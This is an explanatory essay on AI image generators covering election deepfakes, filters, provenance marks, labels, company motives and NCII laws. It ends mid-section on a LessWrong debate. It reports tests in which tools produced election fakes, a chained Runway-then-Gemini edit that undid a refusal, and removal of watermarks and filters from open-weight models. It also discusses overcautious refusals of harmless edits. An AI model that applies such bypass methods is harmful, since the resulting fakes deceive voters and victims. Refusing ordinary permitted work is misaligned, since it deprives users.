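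Suppose that 5% of the requests were meant to deceive, that a fifth of those users gave up when refused, and that one in a hundred of their pictures would have found a large audience. The filter would then have prevented

250,000 × 0.05 × 0.2 × 0.01 = 25

successful deceptions. These percentages are invented, and other reasonable guesses would give 1 or 1,000. The same requests would also lead to far fewer refusals now that OpenAI allows pictures of adult public figures, whether or not anyone was being deceived.

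Testing what gets through is more informative. *Fake Image Factories* describes a 2024 test in which researchers gave 40 prompts to Midjourney, ChatGPT Plus, Microsoft's Image Creator and Stability AI's DreamStudio (Center for Countering Digital Hate, 2024). The tools produced election disinformation in 41% of cases. Midjourney did worst, at 65%, although its guidelines prohibited using it to try to influence an election. If the researchers ran each prompt once on each tool, the other three together produced disinformation about a third of the time.

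The flood of convincing fakes that many experts feared did not arrive in 2024. Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan (2024), in *We Looked at 78 Election Deepfakes*, reviewed cases from elections around the world and found no intent to deceive in half of them. Venezuelan journalists, for example, used AI presenters to avoid government reprisals. For the other half, Kapoor and Narayanan estimated that it would have been cheap to make something similar without AI, by hiring an actor or using ordinary editing software.

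A filter that blocked all 39 deceptive fakes might have prevented very few deceptions, because their makers had other ways to make similar fakes. AARP's *8 Things to Know About Election Disinformation in the Age of AI* gives the example of a viral 2020 video, altered without AI to make Nancy Pelosi sound drunk. But the review covers only fakes that somebody noticed, so it may miss the most convincing ones. A method that takes little effort for one picture can also take a lot for a thousand.

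Many of the best-known AI images of that campaign were too absurd to fool anyone, such as one of Donald Trump riding a cat while holding an assault rifle (Fortune, 2024). PolitiFact found that AI did not drive two of the main false stories in the final weeks, including the claim that immigrants were eating pets. Some experts partly credited safeguards and laws for AI's limited role. The law clearly had some force in one case. The consultant who commissioned a fake phone message in Joe Biden's voice, made in 20 minutes for a dollar, faced a $6 million fine and 13 felony charges.

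### The 2026 midterms

By 2026 the campaigns themselves were using AI heavily. They spent $187 million promoting AI-generated ads in the midterms, more than 3,000 times the 2024 figure (Deck, 2026, *Political campaigns spent $187 million promoting AI-generated ads in the 2026 midterms*), which implies that the 2024 figure was below about $62,000. Republican-affiliated groups made 90% of the ads. The Wesleyan Media Project, which tracks political advertising, found more than 220 ads with AI-generated material, and most did not tell voters where that material came from (Raw Story, 2026, *GOP goes wild on deep fake campaign ads*). No federal rule covers the use of AI in political ads (Dale Leal, 2026, *Political ads made with AI break into the midterms campaign*).

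AI-generated political ads seem to have had little effect on election results. Javaid (2026), in *AI-generated political ads didn't sway voters but they're probably not going anywhere*, notes that James Talarico, one of the most deepfaked candidates of the year, won his Senate race in Texas. Republicans suffered heavy losses despite making most of the ads. These results make a large effect unlikely, but a smaller one is possible, since Talarico might have won by more without the ads.

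Deceptive images could also do harm without changing any votes. Lawrence Norden of the Brennan Center for Justice, a law and policy institute, told Hendrix (2026), in *How AI Is Reshaping Election Information Ahead of the 2026 US Midterms*, that election officials increasingly face threats of violence because of misinformation. A fake picture of ballot stuffing, for example, could endanger a county clerk.

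From February to August, Norden's colleagues tested whether filters would stop such pictures. *LLMs Are Still Making Election Deepfakes Just Days Before the US Midterms* (Ahmed, 2026) reports that every tool produced convincing false content, including depictions of someone stuffing ballots into a drop box, a federal memo about millions of ineligible voters, and a raid on a voter registration drive.

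In *Major AI Models Are More Willing than Ever*, Ahmed and Doyle (2026) report that only one company showed real improvement when they repeated the tests on six image generators in October. ChatGPT answered prompts about election fraud with cartoons, where it had occasionally made realistic fakes before. But Meta AI produced a fake executive order on mail voting that it had refused to make in April, though it garbled some of the text.

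A cartoon is a clever compromise, because it lets a user illustrate an argument about fraud without providing fake evidence of it. Other partial refusals were easier to undo. Runway, a company that makes image and video tools, replaced the ballots in a tampering scene with ordinary mail, but when the researchers uploaded the picture to Gemini, it put the ballots back. A filter that receives only the second request has to detect that changing the envelopes turns an innocent scene into false evidence.

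OpenAI's own September figures look much better than the results of these tests. Its larger model showed a violating picture for 0.35% of hostile political prompts, or about one in 280. OpenAI and the Brennan Center used different prompts and may have counted different things as violations. A realistic picture of an invented person at a ballot box, for example, may be acceptable in a film.

Filters also vary by tool, so a strict filter on one generator won't stop someone who is willing to use another. C.J. Robinson, of the Tow Center for Digital Journalism, reported on a test of six generators with 15 public figures. Grok allowed every request, ChatGPT allowed about half, and OpenAI's video generator Sora was highly restricted.

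State-backed groups can avoid commercial tools altogether. On 20 October, the day after early voting began in Texas, an account on X posted a video, probably AI-generated, that falsely accused Talarico of misconduct. More than 850,000 people viewed it within a day, before X suspended the account. Researchers linked the video to Storm-1516, a Russian group that had made a similar accusation against Tim Walz in 2024 (Council on Foreign Relations' *AI Chatbots Could Lend Influence Campaigns New Credibility*). The next morning, Google's and Microsoft's AI tools were repeating the claim. People who saw the accusation only in a chatbot's answer would not have seen a label on the original video.

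### A signed record: C2PA

One kind of provenance mark follows a standard called C2PA, after the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity, the group of technology and media companies that developed it. The mark is a signed record attached to the image file. For a picture from an AI generator, it works like this:

1. The generator's software runs the finished image through a hash function, which turns a file of any size into a number of fixed length. Changing even one pixel gives a completely different number.
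2. The software writes a record containing the hash, the name of the tool and a statement that AI made the picture.
3. The company signs the record with its private key, a secret number that only the company holds. The software stores the record, the signature and a certificate identifying the company in the image file.
4. A program on the viewer's side hashes the picture again and compares the result with the number in the record. It also checks the signature with the company's public key, which anyone may have, and checks that a trusted authority issued the certificate.

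Leaving aside the part of the file that holds the record itself, the viewer's program accepts a picture *x*′ with record *m* and signature *s* if

H(*x*′) = the hash stored in *m*, and Verify(public key, *m*, *s*) = true.

Nobody can forge the company's signature without the private key, or move the record to a different picture, because the hashes won't match. But anyone can remove the record, even by accident. Many programs drop it when they re-save or shrink an image, and a screenshot creates a new file that contains only the pixels. The result of the check is then "no record" rather than a failure, as it is for nearly every photograph ever taken.

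C2PA therefore works best for people who want to prove where a picture came from, such as press photographers whose cameras sign each photo. Someone passing off an AI picture as real has every reason to remove the record, which takes a few seconds. The signature also doesn't show whether the scene is what it appears to be, since a camera will sign a photo of actors pretending to stuff a ballot box.

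### A hidden signal: SynthID

A watermark avoids the problem of lost metadata by putting the signal in the pixels. Google DeepMind's SynthID is a learned watermark, meaning that neural networks are trained to hide and find the signal. One network makes tiny changes to a picture, and another scores how likely a picture is to contain them. Training penalizes the first network if the changes become visible and the second if its score is wrong. Developers can also crop, compress or recolour the pictures before they reach the second network, so that the networks learn a signal that survives ordinary handling.

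Like a content filter, the detector needs a threshold. An unmarked photograph rarely scores exactly zero, because ordinary textures sometimes resemble the signal by chance. The developer therefore runs the detector on a large set of unmarked pictures and sets the threshold so that only a tiny share of them, called the false-alarm rate, score above it.

In an invented example, unmarked pictures score 0 on average, and scores in every group follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1.

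| Picture | Average score | Flagged at a threshold of 3.1 | Flagged at a threshold of 4.75 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never marked | 0 | 0.1% | 0.0001% |
| Marked and untouched | 6 | 99.8% | 89% |
| Marked, then compressed | 4 | 82% | 23% |
| Marked, then cropped and compressed | 3 | 46% | 4% |

The higher threshold cuts the false-alarm rate from one in a thousand to one in a million, but it misses most of the damaged marks. A strong watermark keeps the scores of damaged pictures far above those of unmarked ones, so the developer can avoid much of this tradeoff.

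Suppose people upload a million pictures to a social network: 980,000 ordinary photos, 10,000 AI pictures with a watermark and 10,000 AI pictures from tools that don't add one. The network compresses them all and uses the lower threshold. It flags 8,200 of the watermarked pictures, 980 ordinary photos and 10 of the unmarked AI pictures. About one flag in nine is on an ordinary photo, even though the detector wrongly flags only 0.1% of such photos.

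The unflagged pictures include 1,800 AI pictures with damaged marks and 9,990 that never had a mark. AI pictures made up 2% of all uploads, and still make up about 1.2% of the unflagged ones. So the absence of a mark is weak evidence that a picture is real, and weaker still if the picture came from someone who set out to deceive, who would have looked for a tool that adds no mark.

### From the mark to the viewer

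OpenAI's April 2026 card describes both C2PA metadata and a watermark, along with internal tools for recognizing the company's images. By September, OpenAI had adopted SynthID, a competitor's watermark, for images from ChatGPT, its coding product Codex and its API. If an image reaches a platform unchanged, the signed metadata can provide details that a watermark may not, such as which tool made it. The watermark may survive a screenshot.

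Neither kind of mark is visible to someone scrolling through a feed. In a letter about Sora published by Senator Jeanne Shaheen's office, OpenAI said it embeds C2PA data so that social platforms can label the videos as AI-generated. The platforms have often failed to do so. In October 2025 the *Washington Post* uploaded a Sora video with its C2PA record to eight platforms. Only YouTube told viewers that the video wasn't real, in a notice hidden in the description. In a larger audit the same year, Indicator found that platforms had labelled only about 30% of 516 AI-generated posts.

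If *m* is the share of fakes made with tools that add marks, *ℓ* the share of those that a platform labels, and *v* the share of viewers who notice a label, the chance that a viewer of a fake learns its origin is

*m* · *ℓ* · *v*.

With Indicator's 30% for *ℓ* and guesses of 80% for *m* and 50% for *v*, the chance of informing a viewer is 12%. If platforms labelled 90% of marked pictures, the chance would rise to 36% with the same watermark. But if a deceiver avoids marking tools nine times out of ten, *m* is 10%, and even 90% labelling would inform only 4.5% of viewers.

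California's AI Transparency Act, which took effect on 2 August 2026, requires makers of image generators with more than a million monthly users to put provenance data in the generated images and offer the public a free detection tool. From 1 January 2027, large online platforms must show users the provenance data they find, and sites that host model weights must not knowingly offer generators that add no mark.

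The EU's AI Act also set 2 August 2026 as the start date for its marking rules, though lawmakers agreed to give generators already on the market a few more months. The Act requires companies that make generators to mark synthetic images in a software-readable form. People who publish deepfakes must disclose that the images are artificial, with lighter duties for satire and art. Both audits predate these rules, so they don't show how well the laws are working.

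People who doubt a picture may well ask a chatbot about it, and Ahmed's team had found that most chatbots misjudged AI images, even ones they had generated themselves. A voter who is wrongly told "this looks authentic" is worse off than one who never asked. In an early test after California's labeling law took effect, the team found that most chatbots still weren't looking for the labels it requires (Ahmed (2026), in *Chatbots Still Bad at Spotting AI-Generated Images Despite New Law*). This is a failure of the chatbots rather than of the marks, since a program can check a signature or a watermark without judging whether the image looks real.

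Companies can also make their marks less noticeable. Gemini put a visible watermark on its test pictures in the spring but had stopped by October. A hidden watermark is harder to crop out than a logo in the corner, but voters can't see it without help.

### What labels do to belief

A label that people notice does make them more sceptical. In *Labeling AI-Generated Media Online* (2025), Wittenberg, Epstein and colleagues ran two experiments in which 7,579 Americans saw labelled social media posts. Some labels described how the content was made, and others warned that it might mislead. Every label reduced belief in the post's claim, but labels that only said AI had made the content had little effect on whether people intended to engage with the post, such as by sharing it.

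An "AI-generated" label can mislead readers when the picture illustrates a true claim. If an honest campaign uses an AI picture to illustrate a true claim about flood damage, and the label lowers belief in that claim, readers end up less well informed. A label reading "this event did not happen" is more useful, but somebody has to establish the facts first, which a watermark can't do.

Labels may also make unlabeled content seem more credible. Pennycook, Bear and colleagues demonstrated this with news headlines in *The Implied Truth Effect* (2020). Participants who saw no warnings were willing to share 29.8% of false headlines. When some false headlines had warnings, participants were willing to share 16.1% of those and 36.2% of the rest. They apparently took a missing warning as a sign that somebody had checked the story.

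The same thing could happen with pictures once people expect AI images to have labels. An unlabelled fake from an open-weight model would then seem more credible because other AI images are labelled. Pennycook and colleagues found that when true headlines were also labelled "true", willingness to share the unlabelled false ones fell to 26.9%, slightly below the original level. For pictures, the equivalent would be cameras that sign genuine photographs, so that viewers learn to treat unmarked pictures as unverified. That will take years, because billions of people own phones that don't sign photos. The experiment tested headlines, so the effect for images could be larger or smaller.

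A fake image can still influence people who accept a warning about it. In *The continued influence of AI-generated deepfake videos despite transparency warnings*, Clark and Lewandowsky showed participants a fake video of someone confessing to a crime. Many still relied on the confession when judging the person's guilt, including some who believed the warning that the video was fake.

Election officials also worry about the opposite error, in which voters doubt real images. *AI is making it harder to trust your own eyes this election* (Walker, 2026) reports the same concern among experts. *What We Now Know About AI and Elections* (Bode and Groome, 2026) describes survey results in which officials' main concerns included AI content undermining public trust in elections. A filter can do little for an official when voters doubt a genuine photo of a sealed ballot box, but a provenance signature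 on the photo at least gives the official some evidence to offer.

### Where both methods fail

Users can remove both filters and provenance marks from open-weight models. If the watermark comes from a separate program, like the filter in Stable Diffusion, anyone running the model at home can leave it out. Researchers at Meta showed in 2023 that a developer can instead train a model so that its weights produce the mark in every picture, but further training can remove the mark, just as it can undo concept erasure. California's rule for hosting sites may at least make unmarked models harder to find.

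People can also attack a watermark directly. *Invisible Image Watermarks Are Provably Removable Using Generative AI* (Zhao et al., 2024) reports removing 93% to 99% of the marks made by one older system. Newer watermarks may be harder to remove, but a company can't replace the marks on pictures it has already released, whereas it can quickly update a hosted filter.

Provenance marks can mislead even when nobody has tampered with them. If a photographer uses an AI tool to remove a lamp post, the photo may carry the same mark as a scene generated entirely by AI. Meta began putting a "Made with AI" label on such photos in 2024, and changed the wording to "AI info" within months because photographers complained. A dishonest politician could exploit this by making a trivial AI edit to an embarrassing but genuine photo and pointing to the mark as proof that it is fake. C2PA can reduce the problem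 by listing the edits, if the platform shows the list and viewers read it.

Filters and provenance marks differ most in how much they harm honest users. A filter that wrongly blocks a cartoonist's picture of a president deprives the cartoonist of the picture, while an accurate mark on it does almost no harm. A company can therefore mark every picture it makes, but it can't refuse every picture that might deceive someone. This is a strong reason to mark political images by default and to refuse only requests with few honest uses, such as a realistic government memo with false voting instructions.

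Refusing to generate an image still avoids two problems with provenance marks, which can be lost before the image reaches voters and depend on social networks that may have little interest in cooperating. Nobody has compared how many people are deceived under each approach. The Brennan Center's tests and the platform audits show only that both often failed in 2025 and 2026.

Filters do more than provenance marks against non-consensual intimate imagery (NCII), because a label does very little for the person in a fake nude. A mark could still give the victim evidence to show a school or an employer that the picture is synthetic, and it can identify the company whose product made it. If that company kept records, police might be able to trace the account.

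### Helping investigators find real children

Child-abuse investigators also need to know whether an image is synthetic, because they can lose time on invented children while a real one is in danger. They have a growing number of AI images to sort through. The Internet Watch Foundation's *AI CSAM Report 2026* (2026) counts 8,029 AI-generated images and videos that the charity assessed in 2025 as showing realistic child sexual abuse.

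A provenance mark would be useful here, but offenders often use open-weight models that add none. The classifier OpenAI released in November 2026 instead analyzes the picture itself. Newsroom America reports that it is the first widely available tool of its kind with a separate signal for whether abuse material may be AI-generated. The National Center for Missing & Exploited Children helped train and evaluate it.

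*OpenAI wants to stop deepfakes from overwhelming child abuse tiplines* (gen-ai.news, 2026) reports that the signal could help investigators decide what to look at first. OpenAI also plans to help train police to use AI tools. The signal's usefulness will depend on how well it works on pictures from many different generators.

If the classifier mistakes a photograph for a synthetic picture, a real child may wait longer for help, whereas the opposite mistake only takes up some of an investigator's time. To use invented numbers, if an agency received 9,000 photographs and the classifier wrongly marked 2% of them as synthetic, 180 photographs of real children would move to the back of the queue. An agency should therefore use the classifier's results to order its work and never to close a case.

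An image correctly identified as synthetic may still involve a real child, since offenders also use AI to alter photos of children they know and of past victims. Investigators still have to find out who the picture shows and who made it. A C2PA record or a watermark could help them identify the maker if the picture came from a hosted product.

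## Whom do companies' filters protect: the public or the company?

A company that blocks a fake nude protects the person depicted and also avoids bad press. Nobody can directly observe which matters more to the company, but the two motives would lead it to put its strictest filters in different places.

### What each motive predicts

Suppose a company cares only about its reputation. Its expected loss from a harmful picture is

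*p* · *L*,

where *p* is the chance that the picture becomes a public story about the company and *L* is what the story would cost. To use invented numbers, let *L* be $10 million, and let *p* be 1 in 100 for a fake nude of a famous singer and 1 in 100,000 for one of an office worker. The company expects to lose $100,000 from the singer's picture and $100 from the office worker's, so it has a thousand times more reason to block the singer's. A company that cared only about people would compare the harm to the two victims, which might be about the same.

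| | If the company protects its reputation | If the company protects the public |
|---|---|---|
| Famous and unknown people | Strictest for celebrities and politicians | Equal protection against equal harm |
| Trademarks | Strict, because the owners have lawyers | Looser, because the harm is mostly economic |
| After a scandal | Tightens | Tightens if the scandal revealed a gap |
| When a rival allows more | Loosens | Loosens only if it expects little extra harm |
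| Images of minors | Very strict | Very strict |

We can infer almost nothing about a company's motive from strict rules for images of minors, since sexual images of children do terrible harm and would also ruin the company's reputation. Tightening a filter after a scandal isn't much better evidence. Microsoft strengthened Designer's prompt check after the fake images of Taylor Swift spread. An embarrassed company would do that, but so might a company that wanted to protect people and had learned of the gap from the news.

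A company's rules about famous people and its responses to competition are better evidence of whether its filters are meant to protect the public or the company. OpenAI has changed its rules often enough to provide a few test cases.

### Realistic faces in 2022

OpenAI explains in *Reducing bias and improving safety in DALL·E 2* that its early bans on uploading realistic faces and depicting public figures were meant to reduce the risk of deceptive content. The upload ban protected private individuals as much as celebrities. It also blocked many harmless edits, so OpenAI was withholding a feature that users wanted.

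OpenAI relaxed the restrictions in steps. The Decoder's *OpenAI's DALL-E 2 may now generate faces* reports that OpenAI first let testers share pictures of invented people, after adding measures to block public figures. In September 2022, the company let users edit photos of real faces. PetaPixel's *AI Image Generator DALL-E Now Allows Users to Edit Human Faces* (2022) quotes OpenAI, which cited improvements in its safety system and requests from users. Some people missed trying out hairstyles on themselves, and a reconstructive surgeon had been using DALL·E to help patients visualize results.

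These are good reasons, but Stable Diffusion had come out about four weeks earlier, so competition could explain the timing as well as OpenAI's account does. The company may have had better safeguards ready and also felt pressure to use them.

After September, strangers could upload a private person's photo, while OpenAI still refused to depict public figures. That looks like a company guarding against the pictures that would most embarrass it. The difference may also be technical, because a filter can look for a celebrity's name in a prompt, but no list of names can identify every private person. Fake pictures of politicians can also deceive millions, so a company concerned with public harm might restrict them first. DALL·E still blocked sexual content, which protected private people from the worst edits.

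The treatment of brands fits the reputation hypothesis more closely. By 2023, OpenAI was replacing references to branded objects with generic descriptions, although a picture of a recognizable can of soda harms almost no one. The practice most likely benefited trademark owners and OpenAI itself, by reducing the company's legal risk.

### OpenAI's explanation in March 2025

When OpenAI launched its new image generator in ChatGPT in March 2025, Joanne Jang, who led the company's work on model behaviour, defended the looser rules in *Thoughts on setting policy for new AI capabilities*. Jang describes a move from blanket refusals in sensitive areas to rules aimed at preventing real-world harm.

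Jang mainly argues that refusals cause losses that a company rarely sees. The company may hear about a picture used to humiliate a colleague, but nobody reports the joke, lesson or useful invention that a filter prevented. Jang therefore objects to requiring people to justify everyday uses against hypothetical worst cases, and admits that for a company "broad restrictions always feel safest (and easiest!)".

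Some of the old refusals had little to do with harm. The system had declined requests to make a person in a picture heavier or make their eyes look more Asian, which implied that these traits were offensive in themselves. Jang writes that OpenAI asked whether its discomfort came from staff members' own preferences or from a real risk. This insider's account describes filters that had spared the company awkwardness without clearly protecting anyone. It supports the critics' view of the older rules and also supports at least some of OpenAI's changes.

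It is harder to tell whom OpenAI's new policy on public figures protects. OpenAI replaced its ban with an opt-out list because it did not want to decide who was important enough for special protection. A company worried only about scandal would probably have kept the ban, since a realistic fake of a president is the sort of picture that makes the news. But The Decoder pointed out that xAI and other competitors imposed fewer restrictions, which may have pushed OpenAI to relax its own.

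An opt-out also requires the person depicted to act. UTS (2025), a commentary from the University of Technology Sydney, noted that politicians seemed either to have chosen not to opt out or not to know they could. Jang offers the opt-out list to anyone OpenAI's models can depict, which in practice means people famous enough to appear often in the training data. The list does little for an office worker whose face reaches the model only when somebody uploads a photo. That person has to rely on OpenAI's rule requiring consent, and the software can't verify that consent was given.

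Jang says OpenAI chose stronger protections whenever a decision involved people under 18. The 2025 generator accordingly refused to edit realistic photos of children, even though this meant turning away some young-looking adults. A company guarding its reputation would also have accepted that drawback.

### What xAI's permissive mode does to the argument

Grok's "Spicy Mode" let users make the sexual pictures that xAI's competitors refused. The reputation hypothesis can still explain this choice, because a company's reputation depends on the audience. Customers who are tired of refusals may prefer a product known for refusing less, and xAI could attract them even if it offended people who would never have subscribed.

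Critics can defend the hypothesis by replacing "reputation" with "commercial interest". But this weakens it, because commercial interest can explain both a strict filter at OpenAI and a loose one at xAI. To make the hypothesis testable, critics have to specify who could cost the company money and which pictures those people object to.

X's January 2026 rule on revealing clothes is one such test, because it covered the public Grok account but not Grok's own app and website. If X mainly wanted to stop the bad publicity, it would restrict the pictures that journalists could count. A company trying to protect the people in the pictures might also have started with the public account, because a picture posted under someone's own photo humiliates them at once, but it is harder to see why such a company would leave the app unrestricted.

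OpenAI's decision to publish the racial gap in its CSAM classifier's detection rates, however, suggests concern for the public. The disclosure invited criticism and gave the tool's users information they needed to protect children. But it may also have earned OpenAI a reputation for honesty, and such benefits make it hard to judge a company's motives from anything it announces.

Companies also have mixed motives. An engineer may build a filter because she has met victims of abuse, and an executive may fund it because he fears a lawsuit.

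### Who can make a filter pay for itself

Card networks such as Visa and Mastercard set rules for the banks that process online payments, and a bank that serves a business those rules forbid risks a penalty. Dropping the business is often cheaper for the bank than reviewing its images. The threat of losing payment services can lead a site to change its rules, as it helped to do at Civitai, but this pressure may also cut off people who make lawful adult art.

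Apple and Google can cut a company off from most new customers by removing its app from their app stores, so even a company that doesn't mind bad publicity may add a filter to stay in them. But the stores earn money from many of the apps they would have to remove, so they need a reason to look for them. The European Commission's *EU ban on AI ‘nudification' apps starts to apply* describes app stores as often the main route to nudify tools. On 2 December 2026, the Commission asked both stores, along with Google Search and Meta, what they were doing to keep such tools from spreading.

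Advertisers mostly care about what appears next to their ads. They can press a social network to clean up its public feed, but they have little reason to object to a picture that one subscriber makes in private. Pressure from advertisers would therefore produce a pattern like the one at X, although the pattern doesn't show that they caused it. A generator funded by subscriptions can largely ignore advertisers.

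Lawsuits can make a company pay for harm that advertisers never see, and can force it to hand over internal documents. But Oregon and Virginia are suing SpaceX partly over what it told the public about Grok's safety, and such suits may have the perverse effect of leading companies to promise less.

The Defiance Act, a US bill, would give victims a broader right to sue the people responsible for making sexually explicit AI images of them. Bloomberg Government's *US Senate Targets Sexual Deepfakes Amid Furor Over Grok Images* (2026) reports that the Senate passed it unanimously on 13 January, during the uproar over Grok. Resemble AI's undated index, *Deepfake laws around the world*, lists the bill as awaiting a vote in the House of Representatives.

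### The United States: removing pictures

The main US law on NCII is the Take It Down Act. Its criminal ban on publishing such images took effect on 19 May 2025, according to *TAKE IT DOWN Act how to comply as the FTC begins enforcement* by IAPP, an association of privacy professionals. The platforms' duties, which the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) enforces, began a year later. Platforms must remove an intimate image and any known identical copies within 48 hours of a valid request (FTC, 2026).

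The penalty can reach $53,088 per violation, so a platform that ignored 100 requests could owe about $5.3 million if each counted as a violation. In September, the FTC's *How to report a platform that doesn't take down your intimate images* (2026) asked victims to report platforms that missed the deadline. NCOSE, which campaigned for the law, reports the first seizures of website domains under it in *Progress! Enforcement of the TAKE IT DOWN Act Gathers Momentum*.

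The law gives an unknown victim the same right as a celebrity to have images removed, but it doesn't require a generator to have a filter. The FTC sent warning letters to 12 companies that offer nudify tools because they appeared to have no process for people to request the removal of images on their platforms. A company could apparently fix that problem by adding a request form and honouring the requests, while continuing to make fake nudes.

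Minnesota went further by passing a law against nudification technology, which xAI sued to block in July 2026. Masnick (2026), in *The Worst Person You Know Just Filed A Good First Amendment Lawsuit*, condemns both nudify apps and Grok's undressing of people, but argues that the law is so broad that it is probably unconstitutional. xAI's obvious commercial interest does not rule out a good legal argument. Vague laws also encourage over-refusal, because cautious companies will block lawful pictures to avoid the risk of breaking the law.

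### The European Union: banning the tools

Since 2 December 2026, the EU has banned AI systems meant to produce CSAM or realistic intimate images of identifiable people without their explicit consent. Stanciuc (2026), in *EU ban on AI nudification apps takes effect*, reports that the European Parliament approved this change to the AI Act in June by 423 votes to 57.

The ban also covers general-purpose generators if they meet both conditions quoted in *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today* (Jarovsky, 2026). Such pictures must be a "reasonably foreseeable and reproducible outcome" that needs no significant technical modification, and the system must lack reasonable and adequate safeguards. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) lists filters among the safeguards, along with cleaning the training data and training the model to refuse. Safeguards are adequate if they match the state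 of the art and "demonstrably prevent or sufficiently reduce" the likelihood of such pictures. A company with a visible but useless filter would have trouble meeting that test.

The wording is ambiguous about open-weight models. The maker of a model like Stable Diffusion may be safe from the ban if switching off an attached filter counts as a significant modification. If it doesn't, the maker may need to change the model itself. Under the regulation, a system's release strategy, including an open-source release, affects which corrective measures are reasonable after someone reports misuse. The Commission is taking comments on draft guidelines until 8 January 2027.

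The ban also defines intimate images narrowly, as those that show sexually explicit activity or exposed intimate parts, such as genitals or female breasts. It excludes partly nude pictures that show neither, so it probably doesn't cover most of the bikini and underwear edits that Grok posted in January, though other laws might. Legislators had reason to draw a clear line, since a broader rule could catch clothing shops and swimwear advertisements, but a company that fears only the fine can ignore the bikini edits.

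For a large company, the maximum fine is €35 million or 7% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, so a company with a turnover of €10 billion could owe €700 million. For small and medium-sized companies, Jarovsky explains, the maximum is whichever figure is lower. A nudify business with a turnover of €5 million would risk at most €350,000, which it might treat as a cost of doing business if it didn't expect anyone to shut it down.

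NewsIreland.EU's *EU bans AI ‘nudification’ but apps still online* (2026) reports that nine of the ten leading nudify sites were still reachable on the afternoon the ban began. The other, governed by Estonian law, was gone. The ten sites received more than 38 million visits in October, including more than six million from the EU. One afternoon is far too short to judge a ban, but about five sixths of the visits came from outside the EU, and blocking the sites in Europe wouldn't necessarily affect those.

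### Britain: prosecuting users and makers

Britain has made both using and supplying such tools a crime. The offence of creating or requesting a fake intimate image took effect on 6 February 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Provisions regarding intimate image-related offences in Data (Use and Access) Act*. Parliament had passed it the previous summer. *Non-consensual Intimate Images* (2026), by the law firm Wiggin, credits the Grok controversy with prompting the government to bring it into force, so governments, like companies, may respond to publicity as well as to harm.

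Since 29 June, the *Crime and Policing Act 2026* has made it an offence to make or supply a generator of fake intimate images. The test is whether a reasonable person would think the defendant made or supplied it for that use. The maximum sentence is three years in prison, and company directors can be liable if they consented. The definition covers programs, services and "information in electronic form", which could plausibly include a model's weights. Defendants can avoid conviction by proving they took all reasonable steps to prevent non-consensual use, so an effective filter directly helps a company's legal defence.

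Osborne Clarke's *Tandem laws expand UK online safety regime* (2026) describes further measures in the Act, including an offence aimed at models optimized to make CSAM and a duty on platforms to remove reported intimate images within 48 hours. Ministers also gained the power to extend online safety duties to AI services. That could allow Ofcom to investigate pictures that the standalone Grok service makes in private, which it currently cannot do.

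### Does the motive matter?

A filter that blocks a fake nude protects the person it would have depicted equally well whether the company acts from conscience or fear of bad press. Laws rely on this. A fine doesn't make a company care about an office worker, but it can make *L* large even when no newspaper would print her story. A complaint system raises *p* by giving her a way to be heard. On this view, critics should ask how many harmful pictures companies' filters prevent instead of whether the companies are sincere.

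A company's motive helps to predict whom its filter will fail to protect. For example, two companies might each face 1,000 attempts to make fake nudes, 800 of celebrities and 200 of private people, and both filters might block 95% of the attempts.

| | Fakes of celebrities that get through | Fakes of private people that get through | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blocks 95% of each group | 40 | 10 | 50 |
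| Blocks 99% of celebrities, 79% of private people | 8 | 42 | 50 |

The two companies could publish the same overall figure even though one lets through more than four times as many fakes of private people. That company's filter would also look better to a journalist who tested it with a celebrity's photo. Outsiders could expose the difference by testing photos of private people and celebrities separately, without knowing the company's motives. The categories in OpenAI's September card are too broad to allow that comparison.

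## Do filters change what people think of AI safety?

For some people, a refused image request may be their only direct contact with anything called "AI safety". Critics worry that the refusal might convince people that AI is safer than it is, or annoy them so much that they stop listening when researchers warn about worse dangers.

Both worries appear in "Public-facing Censorship Is Safety Theater, Causing Reputational Damage", a post on the forum LessWrong from 23 September 2022 by a writer who uses the name Yitz.

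Part of the dispute is over the word "safety". Online platforms have long had "trust and safety" teams, which deal with things like pornography and racist abuse. Researchers who worry about advanced AI use "AI safety" for work on preventing much larger harms, up to AI systems escaping human control and threatening humanity's survival. Yitz argued that companies were giving this research a bad name by using the same word for image filters.

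### Does a filter contain anything?

Yitz began by claiming that a filter does little to contain what a new model can do. Once a company has shown that a model can do something harmful, and has published enough detail for others to copy it, an open version will follow within months. The company escapes blame because somebody else made the copy. Yitz reasoned that if the company really thought the capability was dangerous, it would not release the model at all, so the filter must be there mainly to protect the company from liability.

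The prediction about copies was sound, since Stable Diffusion came out a few months after OpenAI first showed DALL·E 2. The conclusion about motives is weaker, because it assumes that a capability is either too dangerous to release or not dangerous enough to filter. A company can believe that its generator does more good than harm and still want to stop people from using it to make fake nudes of their classmates.

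Several commenters defended filters. One pointed out that a deepfake hurts someone other than the user or the company, and another thought that language models without any checks left too much room for abuse. Yitz accepted that people object much less when a company blocks plainly illegal material, such as child sexual abuse material. How far an open copy of a model undermines the original's filter depends on how much misuse moves to the copy, which nobody has measured.

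### Does a filter hide the problem?

A filter leaves the model itself unchanged, so Yitz concluded that it does not make the model better "aligned", meaning more likely to do what its makers want, but that users who never see the model's worst pictures may think the model is better aligned. Serious faults might also go unnoticed because nobody could look at the blocked results.

One commenter doubted that a filter fools anybody, arguing that people who enjoy Stable Diffusion mostly know it can make violent pictures and regard a filter as an obvious patch. Another said that researchers who study the most severe risks already assume that filtering a model's output won't solve them.

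Unnoticed faults are more of a worry for outsiders than for the company, which can examine whatever its filter blocks. OpenAI did this for its April 2026 system card, but most makers of image generators publish nothing comparable.

Some commenters thought that research on filters might help with larger risks, since both problems involve getting an AI system not to do something. That seems more plausible when the model itself is trained to decline than when a separate program does the filtering. Another commenter replied that researchers could learn the same lessons without imposing the restrictions on users.

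### Does calling it "safety" do damage?

Yitz's evidence for reputational damage was a handful of tweets, which commenters found unconvincing. One noted that none of the tweets had as many as 1,000 likes, and another claimed they could find two tweets arguing the opposite for each one in the post.

Others thought Yitz had the history wrong. Researchers who study present harms, such as biased software, often call their field AI ethics, and they had been arguing with researchers who study severe future risks since long before image generators had filters. One commenter asked who would be put off. It would have to be someone whose opinion will matter, who dislikes filters and would sympathize with research on severe risks, but who can't tell that research apart from filtering.

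A commenter who agreed with Yitz argued that many conservatives and libertarians see filters as technology companies imposing left-wing values, so they also distrust anything else called AI safety. Yitz replied that annoyance with filters wasn't partisan, because people on the left also object when software blocks sex education or gay and transgender topics.

### What Yitz told companies to do

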